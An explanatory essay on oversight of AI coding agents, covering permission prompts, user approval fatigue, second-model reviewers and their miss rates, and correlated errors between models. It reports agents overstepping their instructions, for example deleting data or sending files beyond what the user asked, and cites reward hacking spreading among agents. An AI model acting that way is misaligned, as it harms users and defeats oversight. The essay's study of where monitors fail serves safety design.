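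Before Claude Code runs a project's tests in manual mode, it shows the user a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command "npm test", and a notice that the command requires approval. The user can approve it once, approve it and stop similar prompts, approve it and hand later decisions to the reviewing model, or refuse. According to Anthropic, choosing to stop similar prompts saves a rule that covers future sessions anywhere in the same repository. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends, and reading files needs no approval.

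Products differ in how much they show the user who approves an agent's actions. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's custom actions and the agent Manus show little more than a request to allow the action, while Devin, a coding agent, presents a plan beforehand and the finished changes afterwards. Most prompts show a single one-line command, which can hide much of what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the file contains.

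Codex asks less often because it works inside a sandbox, an area whose limits the operating system enforces. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that by default the agent can edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, but must ask before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. Under these settings, PocketOS's agent would have had to ask before contacting Railway. To prevent the deletion, the person reviewing the request would still have had to notice that the command deleted a volume.

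A standing approval often covers far more than the user had in mind. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to email a brochure to a customer. The user, tired of prompts, chooses "always allow". The approval applies to the email tool, so it also covers any later attachment to any recipient. The equivalent in a hospital would be letting a nurse open every drawer from then on because they once needed an urgent drug.

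Broad approvals are common. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allowed any program written in Python or another language to run, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off. Permissions tend to grow over time, and Wang and colleagues found only two products that gave users any way to narrow them.

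### Approval rates and missed dangers

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic thinks many of them approve without reading, and points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

Neither figure shows much about how carefully people review an agent's actions. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them, and people may reject a plan because they want a different feature rather than because they spotted a danger. Interviews are more direct evidence of why people approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that repeated approvals can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A product that learns its rules from a user's past approvals would also learn from approvals given for these reasons.

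Planted errors give a better measure, as they do for a pharmacy's checkers. Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced an ordinary approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

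The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting a live database might do better. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker and less careful from the start. But alert fatigue in hospitals would lead one to expect the decline, and a refusal rate of 17% is already very low for a danger that was meant to be obvious.

Many users don't review an agent's actions at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80, and uninformative prompts in 31. These counts don't measure how risky each weakness is, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without damage.

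People without a software background do somewhat better on everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these 7 and spent about 142 seconds in total, or eight seconds per action.

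Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that decided on every action. The rule-setting group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so its members still made most decisions themselves. They approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% for those who decided on every action.

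Part of that gap could arise because the most cautious people chose "never" and so saw fewer prompts. That can't explain all of it, because 60% of the overreach went ahead even with the automatic blocks counted. Perhaps people who had written rules felt that the assistant was already under control. Not every approval was a mistake. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome.

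### Better prompts, and fewer of them

A user may need to know what happened several steps earlier to judge an agent's request. Suppose a company tells an agent to send its auditor only the totals of its invoices. The agent builds a file from the full invoices and asks to send it. The auditor and the email tool are both approved, but sending the file would break the instruction.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of prompt on such cases. Eighty volunteers, 20 per prompt, made 12 decisions each, and half of the requests were unsafe.

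| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the summary would show that the attachment came from the full invoices and would go to the auditor. It wouldn't label this a violation, so the user would still have to judge whether it was one.

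Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary's own contribution is uncertain. After adjustment, it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, both groups approved 7 of 30. The participants also had more reason to look carefully than most users do, because half the requests were unsafe.

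Users take twice as long to answer the best prompt as the worst. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests a day would take 55 minutes, and few users would put up with that for long. Better prompts are practical only if there are far fewer requests.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports an internal sample of 10,000 Codex actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. A second model reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user about the other three. A person would need more than six and a half hours to answer 720 good approval prompts, but less than two minutes to answer three.

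Narrower standing approvals can also reduce the number of prompts. Li and colleagues built ConLeash, which offers the user choices such as allowing searches only in the current file or in its folder. It then enforces the choice by fixed rules and asks again only when the agent exceeds the approval. On 984 test sequences, ConLeash let through 98.3% of harmless calls without asking and caught 99.4% of calls that exceeded the approval. In a trial, 16 participants granted these limited standing approvals 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones in an ordinary interface. The trial was small, but it suggests that people choose "always allow" partly because they have no narrower option.

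### A second model as the reviewer

Claude Code's reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and is biased toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and the user takes over.

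Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the full process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% but flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. Anthropic therefore accepted more missed dangerous actions in exchange for about one twentieth as many false alarms. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of a set of broadly similar artificial cases.

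In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The reviewer is good at identifying what a command does but worse at judging whether the user wanted it, much as pharmacy machines are better at checking a drug's identity than whether it is appropriate for the patient.

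Anthropic also gave its reviewer the dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers. It refused 937 of them (89%). The published figures are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Model refused | 137 | 800 |
| Model approved | 6 | 110 |

The model did far better than the testers, but adding a tester behind the model would have helped little (bottom row). The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the model missed. They would have caught about 16 if the two had missed commands independently. Adding a tester would have lowered the share of missed commands only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

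A person who sees three requests a week should be more alert than one who sees hundreds. But in both products the user hears only about actions the reviewer has refused. If the reviewer wrongly approves a deletion, the user gets no prompt, so even an attentive user can't stop it. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Evidence from real use also favours the reviewer, though less firmly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the reviewer. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model graded the harm, and it may have missed some of the same harms as the reviewer.

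### Models that make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, which covered 71 models, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. On the other, which covered 349 models, it was 42%, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

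Models from the same developer shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs. A stronger reviewer will therefore usually make fewer errors than a weak one, but the agent will share a larger proportion of them.

How much this matters depends on how the second model checks. Suppose it works out its own answer to each task and raises an alarm if the two answers differ. It will then catch an error even when its own answer is also wrong, as long as it is wrong in a different way. The share of the first model's errors that gets through is:

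missed errors = m × s

Here m is the share of the first model's errors on which the second model is also wrong, and s is the share of those cases where both give the same wrong answer.

In this example, two models each answer the same 1,000 tasks, with four possible answers per task, and get 10% wrong, so the first model makes 100 errors. The second and third rows of the table use Kim and colleagues' 60% for s. The 50 in the third row is an invented figure for two models that struggle with the same tasks.

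| | Second model also wrong | Same wrong answer | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors, random wrong answers | 10 of 100 | 33% | 3 | 90 |
| Unrelated errors, shared wrong answers | 10 of 100 | 60% | 6 | 90 |
| Errors on the same hard tasks, shared wrong answers | 50 of 100 | 60% | 30 | 50 |

Both models are equally accurate in every row, but the second check removes 97% of the errors in the first row and only 70% in the last. The last pair disagrees on 120 tasks instead of 187 and raises fewer false alarms, so a developer who judges a reviewer by how rarely it objects would choose the pair that catches fewer errors.

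Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Part of that gap may come from giving weaker models a vote. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly.

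These studies used exam questions, and a reviewer that approves or refuses tool calls may behave differently. Kim and colleagues tested a related task, in which a model marks other models' answers. The marker overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted mistakes it would have made too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, found that agents also copy cheating from their teammates while they work, which is a common-cause failure for any team whose members check one another.

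### How to make the second check more independent

Anthropic and OpenAI both review their agents with their own models. Switching to another company's model might help less than expected, because in Kim and colleagues' analysis, having the same developer raised agreement between models by only about 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other.

The choice of reviewer model still matters, because some pairs of models share far more errors than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. The rate ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four pairs. Some of that range could reflect differences in accuracy, because a strong model and a weak one will share few errors. A developer can measure the overlap directly by testing the agent and several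 candidate reviewers on the same planted errors.

A second check also works better when the checker doesn't know the first answer. Anthropic's reviewer model is given the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. When Anthropic included them, the reviewer got worse at catching actions that went too far, probably because the agent's account influenced it. A nurse checking a dose can be influenced in the same way if she hears "5 units" before she reads the syringe.

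The reviewer can also have too little information. A version that was given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Even the chosen version isn't given the tools' outputs, so it can't check whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up, though ordinary code could compare the number with those outputs.

Giving the second checker its own source of information is better than only withholding information from it. Claude Code's reviewer now receives the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work. Hossain and colleagues went further and built a monitor that keeps its own record of which files came from which, without relying on the agent's account. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried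 out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

A check that uses no model, such as a fixed rule against emailing files from outside one folder, is the least likely to share a model's mistakes. On 50 real sessions, ConLeash caught 278 of 291 calls that went beyond the user's approval, and each check took about eight milliseconds. Fixed rules can't judge whether an action is appropriate, so they work best for actions that are never acceptable. The model and the user then have to decide only the cases that need judgement.

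### Language models that check medicines

In 2024, Amazon Pharmacy described a similar combination called MEDIC, which turns a prescriber's instructions into the directions on the label. The language model only picks out the main parts, such as the dose and how often to take it. Ordinary software then assembles the directions according to pharmacy rules and stops if something doesn't fit. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais et al., 2024) reports that near misses fell by 33% when the company tried the system in its live pharmacy.

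Near misses can also fall because staff catch fewer errors, but a separate test suggests that there were fewer errors to catch. On 1,200 expert-reviewed prescriptions, a general language model without these rules produced more than four times as many near misses as MEDIC. The models of that time are now far out of date, but dividing the work between the model and the rules still makes sense, because the rules don't misread a prescription in the same way as the model.

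A later trial addressed appropriateness by testing whether a model can help pharmacists find prescribing errors. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety in 16 clinical specialties* (Ong et al., 2025) compared a model alone, pharmacists alone, and pharmacists working with the model on 40 invented patient cases containing 91 planted errors. Pharmacists working with the model did best, with an accuracy of 61%. For errors that could cause serious harm, they were about 1.5 times as accurate as pharmacists alone.

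This is encouraging because it suggests that the pharmacists and the model did not miss all the same errors. But the combination was still wrong about four times in ten, and the cases contained far more errors than a normal day's prescriptions. In a working pharmacy, alert fatigue and automation bias could reduce the benefit. A pharmacy could guard against automation bias by having the pharmacist record her concerns before seeing the model's list. This would also show which errors each of them tends to miss.
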